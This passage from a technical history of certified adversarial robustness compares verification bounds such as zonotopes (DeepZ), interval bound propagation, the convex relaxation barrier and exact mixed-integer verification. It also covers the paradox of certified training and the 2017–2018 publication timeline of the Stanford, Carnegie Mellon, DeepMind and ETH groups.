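Intervals again give an upper bound of 4 on S. zBox gives 1 + β1 and 1 + β2 for the two units, so its bound is also 4, because both units are undecided and zBox discards the shared terms of both. Shared terms help zBox only at units that are always on. If the input were (3, 0), both units would be on throughout the box and S would equal 2x1. The zonotope would give the exact maximum of 8, while intervals would give 10.

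zDiag gives e1 + e2 + 1 + β1 for the first unit and e1 − e2 + 1 + β2 for the second. The e2 terms cancel in the sum:

S = 2e1 + 2 + β1 + β2

zDiag gives an upper bound of 6 here, which is looser than the bound from plain intervals. It tracks the two units' dependence on the same inputs, but it allows each unit to reach 4 when neither can exceed 2. In this case the ReLU rule adds more error than the cancellation removes. The two parallelograms have the same area here, so area is no basis for choosing between the rules. zSwitch gives 4 or 6, depending on which rule it picks, and zSmooth gives something in between.

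### DeepZ and the slope in the middle

Later in 2018 the ETH group found a better rule. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, looked at all the parallelograms with vertical sides that enclose the ReLU and chose the one with the smallest area. Let λ be the slope of its other two sides. As λ rises from 0, the area is (1 − λ) · u · (u − ℓ), which shrinks until λ reaches u/(u − ℓ). Beyond that point the area is λ · (−ℓ) · (u − ℓ), which grows. The best slope is therefore u/(u − ℓ), and the rule for an undecided unit becomes:

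z = λẑ + μ + μη, with λ = u/(u − ℓ) and μ = −uℓ/(2(u − ℓ))

The new error term η lies between −1 and 1. In DeepZ, the verifier that Singh and colleagues built on this rule, η is a shared term, so later layers can cancel it.

For the two hidden units in the small network, λ and μ are both 1/2, and the area falls from 8 to 4. The sum is now:

S = e1 + 1 + η1/2 + η2/2

| Transformer | First hidden unit | Lowest S | Highest S |
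|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, zBox | 1 + β1 | 0 | 4 |
| zDiag | e1 + e2 + 1 + β1 | −2 | 6 |
| DeepZ | (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + η1/2 | −1 | 3 |

DeepZ gives the same bounds on S as Wong and Kolter's backward pass, so it gives no certificate either. DeepMind's method also produced the three upper bounds, with both multipliers set to 0, −1 and −1/2 in turn.

Singh and colleagues derived similar rules for the sigmoid and tanh functions, giving the sides of the parallelogram the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends of the range. They also accounted for rounding error, which most certifiers ignored. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a bound that is correct on paper can come out slightly too low. DeepZ stores every coefficient as a small interval and rounds its lower end down and its upper end up, which keeps the proof valid on a real machine.

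On an MNIST network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ certified as many images as Fast-Lin, a certifier published the same year by Weng and colleagues, and ran up to 2.5 times as fast. AI2 was slower than both and certified fewer images. DeepMind's March method exceeded the ten-minute time limit on every run.

### Certificates for networks trained with DiffAI

DiffAI trained its networks with intervals, the cheapest domain. Checking a finished network takes one pass per image instead of hundreds, so it can afford a more precise domain. Singh and colleagues used DeepZ's zonotopes to check networks trained with a system based on DiffAI, on the first 100 test images of each data set:

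| Task | Hidden units | ε | Share certified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST (residual) | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The time rises with ε because every undecided unit adds a shared error term, and a larger box leaves more units undecided.

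With a sample of only 100 images, if DeepZ certifies 97, the share for all similar images could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The property that Singh and colleagues define also requires only that every image in the box get the same label, not that the label be correct, so 97% certified does not necessarily mean a certified error of 3%. With those reservations, the MNIST results at 0.1 look about as good as those of the best single network from Carnegie Mellon, which had a certified error of 3.67% on that task. On CIFAR-10, DiffAI seems to have been behind. It certified 50% of images at a budget of about 1.5/255, whereas Wong and colleagues certified 53.89%, all correctly classified, at the larger budget of 2/255.

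How a network was trained mattered at least as much as its size. DeepZ certified 95% of the MNIST images at a budget of 0.1 for a small convolutional network with 3,604 hidden units, trained with DiffAI. DeepZ could also certify adversarially trained networks, but at smaller budgets. For a fully connected network with 3,010 hidden units, trained on attacks with ε = 0.3, it certified 95% at 0.04. On CIFAR-10, DeepZ certified 75% of the images at 0.01 for a small convolutional network trained with DiffAI, and fewer for an undefended network of the same design. Adversarial training made little difference to the share certified for larger, fully connected CIFAR-10 networks.

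### Deeper networks, and what the extra precision bought

Interval errors grow from layer to layer because each layer multiplies them by the absolute values of its weights. In a network with 18 layers, the bounds can become so large that they overflow before the computer calculates a loss, so training cannot start. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2020; first released in 2019) addressed this in three ways.

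They added "abstract layers", which change the shape's description but have no effect when the network runs on an ordinary image. A correlation layer turns some of the private errors into shared ones. The shape still contains exactly the same points, but later layers can now cancel these errors. A decorrelation layer removes some shared errors and adds their absolute values to the private ones, which saves computation but loosens the bound.

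Another abstract layer computes a loss partway through the network, where the limits are still finite. It penalises units whose ranges overlap, on the theory that units with non-overlapping ranges are easier for a later layer to separate.

The third change was to the training schedule. The usual approach starts with the original image and gradually enlarges the box around it. Mirman and colleagues instead start with a random point in the full box and enlarge a smaller box around that point until it fills the full box. On SkipNet-18, an 18-layer network, the usual schedule left the clean error at 89.8%, the level of guessing, while the new one reduced it to 71.5%.

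They trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested on all 10,000 test images. They checked the networks with the hybrid zonotope domain, except for the huge DenseNet-100, which they could check only with boxes.

| Network | Hidden units | Seconds per training pass | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 303 | 59.8% | 76.8% |
| SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | 260 | 71.6% | 78.8% |
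| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 233 | 67.7% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-Large | 639,000 | 527 | 61.9% | 97.0% |

ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 had certified errors of around 80%. They were by far the largest networks with certificates at the time, the larger having 967,000 hidden units, but their size did not make them more robust. DeepMind's much smaller convolutional network from May 2018 had lower clean and certified errors than either, at nearly the same perturbation budget. In the ETH group's table, the smallest network has the lowest certified error. Mirman and colleagues suspect that the very deep networks first learn to use the short paths through their skip connections, and so behave at first like smaller networks.

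The evidence for the correlation layers is also mixed. On ResNet-Tiny, with everything else equal, adding a few well-placed ones lowered the certified error from 82.3% to 80.4% and lengthened a training pass from 130 to 220 seconds. Using many more of them lengthened the pass to 345 seconds and gave a slightly higher certified error of 80.8%. On SkipNet-18, a combination of abstract layers more than tripled the training time and raised the certified error from 79.5% to 81.5%, although the clean error fell by a percentage point. The networks with the most skip connections used none of these additions except a correlation step before the final layer, which all the networks shared. That step lets errors common to two scores cancel when the margin between them is computed.

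### Work since 2025

Researchers have since applied the same idea to a network's weights. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) builds on Abstract Gradient Training, which uses interval arithmetic to enclose sets of possible weights as well as sets of inputs. Such a set of weights can be used to bound the loss on each example.

Later work has made the original analyses faster. Gagandeep Singh, the first author of the DeepZ paper, now works at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign on software that generates efficient code for them. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) introduced Neuton, which turns a short description of a domain and its transformers into a program that processes whole layers at once. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) built Scepter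 on top of Neuton. Much of the work in these analyses is deciding which coefficients can be non-zero and how to store them. These decisions often depend only on the network's architecture, so Scepter makes them once and reuses them for every image and set of weights.

Scepter leaves the bounds unchanged but computes them faster and on larger networks. On ordinary processors, it ran DeepZ 522 times as fast as the ETH group's own software. On a graphics card, it completed DeepZ on a ResNet-18 with 558,000 neurons, 7.8 times as many as the largest network any competing implementation completed. DeepZ still failed on a ResNet-50 with 2.94 million neurons, but interval analysis ran on a network with 13.6 million.

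## How the four bounds compare, and why looser ones trained better

On the small network, Wong and Kolter's backward pass, DeepMind's best multipliers and ETH's DeepZ all gave 3 as the upper bound on S. The agreement reflects a limit on tightness shared by the whole family of methods to which these three belong, as Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in 2019 in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. But tighter bounds did not reliably lead to better training results. By then, DeepMind had already overtaken the tighter methods on most benchmarks by using plain intervals, which give a looser bound of 4 on the small network.

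### One family and its limit

A network alternates linear steps with activation functions. Methods in the family keep every linear step exact and replace each activation function σ with a pair of inequalities:

σ_low(ẑ) ≤ z ≤ σ_high(ẑ)

As before, ẑ is the unit's input and z is its output. Each method encloses σ between a convex lower function and a concave upper one over the whole range between the unit's pre-activation bounds. The methods differ in which pair they choose, and in whether they solve the resulting problem fully or only compute a quick bound on its optimum. DeepZ uses two parallel lines. CROWN, a certifier from 2018, uses the same upper line but chooses the lower one separately for each undecided unit. It uses z ≥ 0 if the unit's range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and z ≥ ẑ otherwise.

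The tightest pair is the greatest convex function below σ and the smallest concave function above it. For a ReLU, these two functions enclose a triangle. No method in this family can give a tighter bound than the optimum of the problem that uses the tightest pair at every unit. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

The barrier also applies to DeepMind's dual, even though the dual uses the original activation functions without relaxing them. Dvijotham and colleagues had already proved that for ReLU networks the dual's optimum equals the linear program's. Salman and colleagues extended this result to sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and max-pooling over non-overlapping windows.

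Both Stanford bounds fall outside the family. The gradient bound from January 2018 limits how fast the margin can change and puts no region around the activation functions. The semidefinite relaxation from November 2018 constrains products of different units' values, whereas methods in the family handle each activation separately. Salman and colleagues also did not see how to extend the semidefinite approach to functions such as max-pooling.

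| Method | Upper bound on S | Certificate (bound below 2.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | 2 | yes |
| Stanford, semidefinite | 2.41 | yes |
| Carnegie Mellon, backward pass | 3 | no |
| DeepMind, best multipliers | 3 | no |
| ETH Zurich, intervals | 4 | no |

Salman and colleagues computed the limit itself to find out how much the barrier matters on real networks. They solved two linear programs for every hidden unit to get the best pre-activation bounds the family allows, and then one for each wrong class. Their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table below gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, with a range where the exact verifier reached its one-hour limit on some images.

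| Training | ε | Attack error | True worst-case error | Certified error, family's limit | Certified error, backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

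For the adversarially trained network, at least 27% of the test images are provably safe, but no method in the family can certify them. Solving the relaxation exactly recovers only about ten of the percentage points that the backward pass loses. On the networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, the family's limit is within three points of the true value. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle when checking networks that weren't trained for certification, but a minor one for networks trained on a bound from the family.

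Salman and colleagues trace part of the looseness to the relaxation treating each unit's range separately from the others in its layer. Errors also accumulate because each layer's limits depend on those of earlier layers. One way past the barrier still works on single units, but uses the limits on each term entering the unit as well as the range of their sum. In the small network, x1 is at most 1, so h1 can never exceed 1 + x2 and h2 can never exceed 1 − x2. Adding these limits gives S ≤ 2, which is exact. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops tighter single-unit inequalities into two verification algorithms, the faster of which outperformed the best possible method restricted by the barrier.

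### Certified error on MNIST

MNIST at a budget of 0.1 is the one task for which all four groups' methods have results.

| Method (2018 unless stated) | Hidden units | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, gradient bound | 500 | 4.2% | 35% |
| Carnegie Mellon, backward pass (2017) | 4,804 | 1.80% | 5.82% |
| Carnegie Mellon, random projections, single network | 48,064 | 1.08% | 3.67% |
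| DeepMind, predictor-verifier | about 19,000 (estimate) | 1.20% | 4.44% |
| ETH Zurich, DiffAI, checked with DeepZ | 34,688 | not reported | 3 of 100 images lacked a certificate |
| DeepMind, intervals with a new schedule | up to 230,000 (CIFAR-10 version) | 1.06% | 2.23% |

These figures rank the published systems but are weak evidence about the bounds themselves. The networks differ in size by a factor of several hundred, and the Stanford method could not use convolutional layers. The groups also verified their networks differently. The 2.23% in the last row comes from an exact verifier, and intervals alone give 2.92% for the same network. The ETH figure covers only 100 images and does not account for whether their labels are correct.

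The closest thing to a controlled comparison uses a network with 500 hidden units that Wong and Kolter trained to match Stanford's design. When each group used its own bound, this network had a lower certified error than Stanford's but a higher attack error. Raghunathan and colleagues later measured both kinds of network with their November relaxation and found a certified error of 20% for each, so the two training methods were about equally good by that measure. Most of the difference between 35% and 5.82% in the table therefore probably comes from the convolutional network rather than the choice of bound.

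### What exact verification found

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, a paper they later revised to cover the 2018 networks, used a faster exact verifier to find out how many of the uncertified images an attacker could really change. They describe each undecided ReLU with a switch a, which must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ ẑ

z ≤ u·a

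z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third lines force z to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force z to equal ẑ. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle again. In the small network at (1, 0), for example, h1 can reach 1.5 when a = 3/4, but it can't exceed 1 when a is 0 or 1. The solver starts by allowing fractional values and splits the problem into cases only where it has to.

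The verifier by Tjeng and colleagues is fast mostly because it leaves few units that could be either on or off. It computes quick interval bounds for every unit, then solves linear programs only for the units those bounds leave undecided. It also drops any wrong class that provably cannot win. It was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex.

| Network (MNIST) | ε | Clean error | Attack error | True worst-case error | Earlier certified error |
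|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, small | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Carnegie Mellon, large | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% |
| Carnegie Mellon, small | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Carnegie Mellon, small | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
| Stanford | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% |
| Adversarially trained, small | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | none |

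The small Carnegie Mellon network was the first MNIST classifier whose exact worst-case error at this budget was known. Of the 582 test images that were misclassified or could not be certified, 438 were misclassified or open to attack, and the iterative attack had found 411 of those. The bound was therefore too loose to certify the other 144. Some of this gap may come from how the attack is defined, since Tjeng and colleagues require altered pixels to stay between 0 and 1, while Wong and Kolter's bound allows any change within the budget, even outside that range.

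Both kinds of estimate get worse at larger perturbation budgets. At ε = 0.4, the attack underestimated the true error by almost ten percentage points, and the certificate overestimated it by more than 13.

Stanford's network was hard to verify exactly. For a typical image, about 298 of its 500 units were undecided, and the solver could not rule out any wrong class in advance. The solver ran out of time on some images, but the semidefinite bound had certified 372 of them. Counting those as safe lowers the upper limit from 30.81% to about 27%.

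The adversarially trained network weakens the case for certified training the most. It has the same design as Carnegie Mellon's small network but about half the clean error, and its true worst-case error, which lies between 4.21% and 7.21%, may be no higher than that network's. The clear advantage of certified training here was easier verification. The exact verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on the Carnegie Mellon network and 136 seconds on the adversarially trained one, which had more than four times as many undecided units.

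### Training on intervals alone

Five months after the predictor-verifier paper, DeepMind dropped the learned multipliers. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks with nothing but interval arithmetic. The ETH group's DiffAI and DeepMind's own constant verifier had already done this, but Gowal and colleagues found a training procedure that made it work much better. Interval bound propagation, or IBP, has four steps:

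1. **Carry the box through the hidden layers.** A linear layer acts on the centre and radius of each interval, as in the earlier DeepMind paper. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the lower and upper limits gives the new limits. In the small network, each hidden unit goes from the range −2 to 2 to the range 0 to 2.
2. **Bound the margins directly.** The last layer is linear, so the algorithm subtracts the right class's weights from the wrong class's before it applies the intervals. Suppose a hidden unit ranges from 0 to 2 and adds equally to both scores. Separate limits on the two scores would add 2 to the bound on the margin, but after the subtraction the unit contributes nothing.
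3. **Mix two losses.** The training loss is κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss. The worst-case loss is the usual cross-entropy, computed as if every wrong class had reached the upper limit of its margin. (Here κ weights the ordinary loss, whereas in the May paper it weighted the penalty.)
4. **Increase the difficulty slowly.** Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. Over time κ falls, usually to 1/2, and ε rises to its target.

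The target for ε can be larger than the budget used in testing. The best MNIST network for a budget of 0.1 came from training at 0.2, and the best for 0.3 came from training at 0.4. When Gowal and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time, they found that the gradual increase in ε was necessary. Cross-entropy gave better results than the hinge loss DiffAI had used, and bounding the margins directly gave a small further improvement.

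IBP's bounds also take little computation, about as much as two ordinary passes through the network. On the small MNIST network, a training epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with adversarial training and two minutes with Carnegie Mellon's random projections.

Gowal and colleagues retrained networks with Carnegie Mellon's method, then checked these and their own networks with Tjeng's exact formulation, using a linear program when time ran out. This avoids the bias each bound has towards networks trained on it.

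| Task | ε | Carnegie Mellon, clean error | Carnegie Mellon, certified error | IBP, clean error | IBP, certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.01% | 1.06% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 3.22% | 7.27% | 1.66% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.92% | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36.01% | 49.96% | 29.84% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.03% | 79.21% | 50.51% | 67.96% |

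IBP's advantage is small at small budgets and very large at large ones. At 2/255 the retrained networks tied, and Carnegie Mellon's own published network beat both, with a certified error of 46.11%. The comparison somewhat favours IBP because Carnegie Mellon's method was too slow for the largest of the three network designs, and DeepMind could also do far more tuning. But neither factor seems large enough to explain the gap between Carnegie Mellon's 26.92% and IBP's 8.05%.

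Training produced networks on which interval bounds were fairly tight. On the MNIST network at a perturbation size of 0.3, intervals alone gave a certified error of 8.21%, barely above the exact verifier's 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals gave 68.44% and the exact verifier 67.96%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where intervals gave 55.88% and the exact verifier 49.98%. Training can tighten interval bounds by finding weights that depend less on cancellation between contributions from the same input.

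Because IBP needs little computation, DeepMind could also use it to train a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. At a budget of 1/255, the network had a certified error of 93.87%. This was the first ImageNet certificate better than random guessing among the 1,000 classes, which would give an error of 99.9%. But the network misclassified 84.04% of the images even without an attack, compared with 48.84% for an ordinary network of the same design.

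### Why the loosest bound trained best

Carnegie Mellon's bound certifies far more than intervals do on an ordinary network, but training with intervals gave better results. Other groups found the same with other tight relaxations and called it the paradox of certified training. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues compared five relaxations on the same networks in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021). They measured tightness by how much each relaxation could certify on an ordinary MNIST network over a range of budgets. They then trained a convolutional MNIST network with each relaxation at a budget of 0.3.

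| Relaxation | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid zonotope, with intervals at undecided units | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN, with intervals for the hidden units' limits | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, equivalent to Wong and Kolter's backward pass | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

A perfect optimiser would never produce this order for the first two rows. The hybrid zonotope is provably at least as tight as intervals on every network, so the weights that let intervals certify 86.8% of the images would let the hybrid zonotope certify at least as many. Gradient descent fails to find such weights when training with the hybrid zonotope. Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties of the training loss that could explain this failure.

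One factor is **continuity**. Some relaxations change their rule abruptly as the weights change. Suppose a network has an input x between −1 and 1, a hidden unit h = max(0, x + w) with an adjustable weight w, and an output h + 1. When w is zero or slightly negative, CROWN uses the lower line h ≥ 0 and gives the output a lower bound of 1. When w is slightly positive, CROWN switches to h ≥ x + w, and the lower bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect this jump, so a training step can cross it and suddenly loosen the bound. The hybrid zonotope also jumps when an undecided unit becomes always on, because the rule switches from an interval to an exact equation.

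The other property is **sensitivity**, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If every weight in the first layer moves a distance δ along the gradient, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. In DeepZ and Wong and Kolter's method, every undecided unit multiplies its signal by u/(u − ℓ), and both the numerator and denominator depend on δ. Adding many such fractions gives a ratio of polynomials whose degree, for a network with two hidden layers of M units, can reach 6M² in the worst case, or 60,000 if M is 100. Jovanović and colleagues' plots of real networks also show more curves and local peaks for the sensitive relaxations, and gradient descent can get stuck on these.

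Of the four bounds, only intervals are both continuous and insensitive. DeepZ is sensitive, the hybrid zonotope is discontinuous, and CROWN is both. Intervals certified the most images in almost every test on four data sets. The one exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where the version of CROWN with interval limits certified 41.1% of the images, compared with 40.4% for intervals.

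This pattern fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because every relaxation except intervals has at least one defect. A second experiment, in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened the intervals before every ReLU, is more convincing. One version widened the intervals at both ends by a fixed amount, which keeps the loss continuous. The other versions widened them by a fraction of that amount, and the fraction follows a sawtooth pattern with an adjustable number of jumps. These versions are always tighter than the first, so they should train better if tightness is all that matters.

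With a maximum widening of 2, the continuous version certified 73.4% of the images on average. The sawtooth with the fewest jumps certified 78.3%, so the extra tightness helped. The figure fell to 68.0% with 100 times as many jumps, 24.9% with 300 times as many, and 11.3% with 1,000 times as many, which is about what a network gets by labelling every image a 1. Discontinuity can therefore ruin training even when the bound is tighter. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sensitivity in the same way.

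Jovanović and colleagues tried many modifications to make tight relaxations easier to train, but none beat plain intervals. Modifications that removed one defect often introduced another or loosened the bound.

According to Jovanović and colleagues, some other researchers had suggested that tight relaxations train worse because they constrain the network too heavily. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) starts from the opposite expectation, that a tighter bound should constrain the network less. It attributes the worse training to an irregular loss and proposes smoothing that loss. It credits this explanation to both Jovanović and colleagues and an earlier paper by Lee and colleagues (2021). Lee and colleagues' theory requires a continuous loss, so it cannot explain the failures of CROWN or the hybrid zonotope.

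A more mundane explanation is that interval bounds take little compute, so researchers can train larger networks and tune them more. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) found that papers on certified training often used different schedules and verifiers, and systematically under-tuned the methods they compared, which is a good reason to distrust small differences between published results. But larger networks and more tuning cannot fully explain the paradox, because Jovanović and colleagues used the same networks throughout and reached the same conclusions with different starting weights, learning rates and optimisers.

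The paradox also applies less widely than its name suggests. Jovanović and colleagues ran their main tests at large perturbation budgets, 0.3 on the two MNIST-style data sets and 8/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. At 2/255, intervals had no advantage in certified error in DeepMind's results.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

CROWN-IBP (2020) is a compromise between intervals, which are easy to train on but too loose, and relaxations that are tight but hard to train on. It adds a CROWN bound to the interval loss early in training, then phases that bound out. Jovanović and colleagues found that it often beats intervals alone.

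Later methods tighten the interval bounds used in training by no longer requiring them to be valid. SABR (Müller et al., 2023) runs an attack, draws a small box around the point the attack finds, and carries only this box through the network. CC-IBP (De Palma et al., 2024) takes a weighted average of the attack's result and the interval bound. On the small network, an attack that reaches the corner (1, 1) gives S = 2 and the interval bound is 4, so equal weights give 3.

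Such a number is generally neither a lower nor an upper bound on the worst case, so it cannot be used to certify robustness. As with Carnegie Mellon's random projections, researchers get the certificate after training, by running a sound verifier on the finished network. The weighting also lets them choose how much clean accuracy to give up to make the network easier to verify.

These methods modify intervals but have not replaced them. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. Work in 2026 has added distillation, in which the network being trained also learns from a second network, the teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses teachers that resist attacks but have no certificates. Its gains roughly match the best from other recent algorithms,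 though training or verification takes noticeably more computation.

That comparison covers CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and reduced versions of ImageNet at 1/255, but not CIFAR-10 at 8/255. There, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, Lipschitz-based methods are the "unquestioned state-of-the-art". These methods limit how fast a network's scores can change with its input. Jovanović and colleagues mention one example, the ℓ∞-distance net, in which each unit computes the distance between its input and a stored point instead of a weighted sum. The distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. If no input value changes by more than ε, neither does this distance, and the same holds in every later layer. The right class's lead over any other class can then shrink by at most 2ε, so an image is safe if the lead is larger than that. The Stanford gradient bound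 also limited the slope, but for a network whose design did nothing to keep it small.

Randomised smoothing, a statistical alternative to convex relaxations, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. It works on larger networks, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and every prediction takes extra computation.

### What certification costs, and whether the budgets are worth it

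In DeepMind's 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network misclassified 16.66% of the test images. IBP raised this to 29.84% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and to 50.51% at 8/255, while adversarial training on the same architectures gave 15.54% and 20.33%. Later methods have focused on reducing this loss of accuracy, and Mao and colleagues conclude that cleverly weakening the constraint on the network is crucial, especially for large budgets. There is still a trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, which makes it hard to name a single best method. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* also describes robustness from convex relaxations as lowering clean accuracy.

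Perturbation budgets have hardly changed. Researchers in 2026 were still comparing methods on downscaled ImageNet images at 1/255, as DeepMind did in 2018, and even 2/255 is less than 1% of a pixel's range. An attacker who can alter an image has no reason to stay within such a limit, and Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that defining a more realistic set of changes remains an open problem. Adversarial training preserves more accuracy on unaltered images than certified training does, and the exact checks on MNIST suggest that the robustness it produces can be real.

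The best argument for continuing is that attacks still miss adversarial examples, as one did on the Carnegie Mellon network at a budget of 0.4. In DeepMind's example, at a budget of only 0.1, an attack with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to change the network's correct classification of an 8, but exhaustive search found a change that made the network classify it as a 2. Without the exact verifier, both networks would have looked safer than they were. Mao and colleagues also see signs that certified training could help networks handle data unlike their training data, which would be useful even without an attacker.

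For photographs, the case for deploying certified networks as a defence is weak, because users would give up a lot of accuracy for protection against a kind of attack that is easy to avoid. The case is stronger where the box describes a real source of error, such as the known tolerance of a sensor. The aircraft networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex had five inputs, and a proof covering every reading within the tolerance would be useful to engineers working on a system like that.

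## Who published what, when, and with knowledge of whom

All four groups' training papers became public between late October 2017 and July 2018, but their order depends on which date one counts. Researchers submit a paper to a conference, often post it on the public server arXiv, and present it up to nine months after submission. Carnegie Mellon's paper appeared on arXiv almost three months before Stanford's, but by then the Stanford paper had already been public elsewhere for a few days, without its authors' names.

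The table lists the main dates. ICLR and ICML are two of the largest machine-learning conferences.

| Date | Group | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2017 | Stanford | Steinhardt presents the semidefinite relaxation at a workshop |
| By 27 October 2017 | Stanford | Anonymous submission to ICLR |
| 2 November 2017 | Carnegie Mellon | First version on arXiv, with names |
| December 2017 | Carnegie Mellon | Kolter presents the paper at a NIPS workshop |
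| 29 January 2018 | Stanford | ICLR announces its decisions; first arXiv version, with names |
| February 2018 | Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich | ICML submission deadline |
| March 2018 | DeepMind | Verification paper |
| 30 April to 3 May 2018 | Stanford | ICLR takes place |
| May 2018 | ETH Zurich | AI2 appears at a security conference |
| May 2018 | DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon | Predictor-verifier paper; random-projection paper |
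| 8 June 2018 | Carnegie Mellon | Third arXiv version of the first paper |
| 10 to 15 July 2018 | Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich | ICML takes place, with Wong and Kolter's paper and DiffAI |

### Stanford's head start

The earliest dated evidence of any of the four training methods is Jacob Steinhardt's talk *Provably Secure Machine Learning*, given in Palo Alto on 14 September 2017. In his slides, he wrote the verification of a ReLU network as a non-convex quadratic program, relaxed it to a semidefinite program, and used the dual to get differentiable upper bounds. Training on a certificate was already part of the method, since he listed as an advantage that one "can train against upper bound to generate robust networks". He credited the work to Raghunathan, Liang and himself, and already had results. He didn't mention bounding the gradient in the slides, so the method may have changed before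 the paper.

The same talk suggests that the Stanford group got the idea from its work on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds bad examples to the training set. Steinhardt also presented this work, which he had done with Koh and Liang. In that work too, the exact worst case was intractable, and the group had replaced it with an upper bound it could compute. One of the general lessons on Steinhardt's summary slide was to train or optimise against the certificate.

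The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) took submissions until 27 October 2017. According to its *Open Review FAQ*, anyone could read and comment on a paper as soon as it was uploaded. Reviewing was double-blind that year, so the Stanford paper appeared without names. Raghunathan and colleagues posted a signed version on arXiv on 29 January 2018, the day ICLR announced its decisions. They had probably waited for the decision, which would explain why the arXiv dates make Stanford look slower than it was.

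### Six days later at Carnegie Mellon

Wong and Kolter posted their paper on 2 November, six days after the ICLR deadline. They already knew of the Stanford paper, which they cited as "Anonymous [2018]" because ICLR supplied a reference without authors for citing papers under review. They noted that it had come out a few days earlier, that it was under anonymous review, and that they had not contacted its authors. They do not seem to have submitted their own paper to ICLR, and took it to ICML.

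Wong and Kolter probably didn't take the idea from Stanford's submission. They would have had only six days to derive a dual network, write the software and train classifiers with it. The mathematics is also different, and each bound was almost useless on the other group's network, which would be surprising if one were an adaptation of the other.

A less direct influence is harder to rule out, because Steinhardt gave his talk seven weeks before the Carnegie Mellon paper appeared. The agenda in *Welcome*, the workshop's opening slides (McDaniel, Boneh and colleagues, 2017), lists speakers from Google, Stanford, Penn State, MIT, the Army Research Laboratory, Berkeley and Virginia. None came from Carnegie Mellon, DeepMind or ETH Zurich, but the agenda doesn't show who was in the audience or what they told their colleagues. Wong and Kolter could have learned at most the general idea of training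 on a differentiable upper bound this way, since they had to find their own bound.

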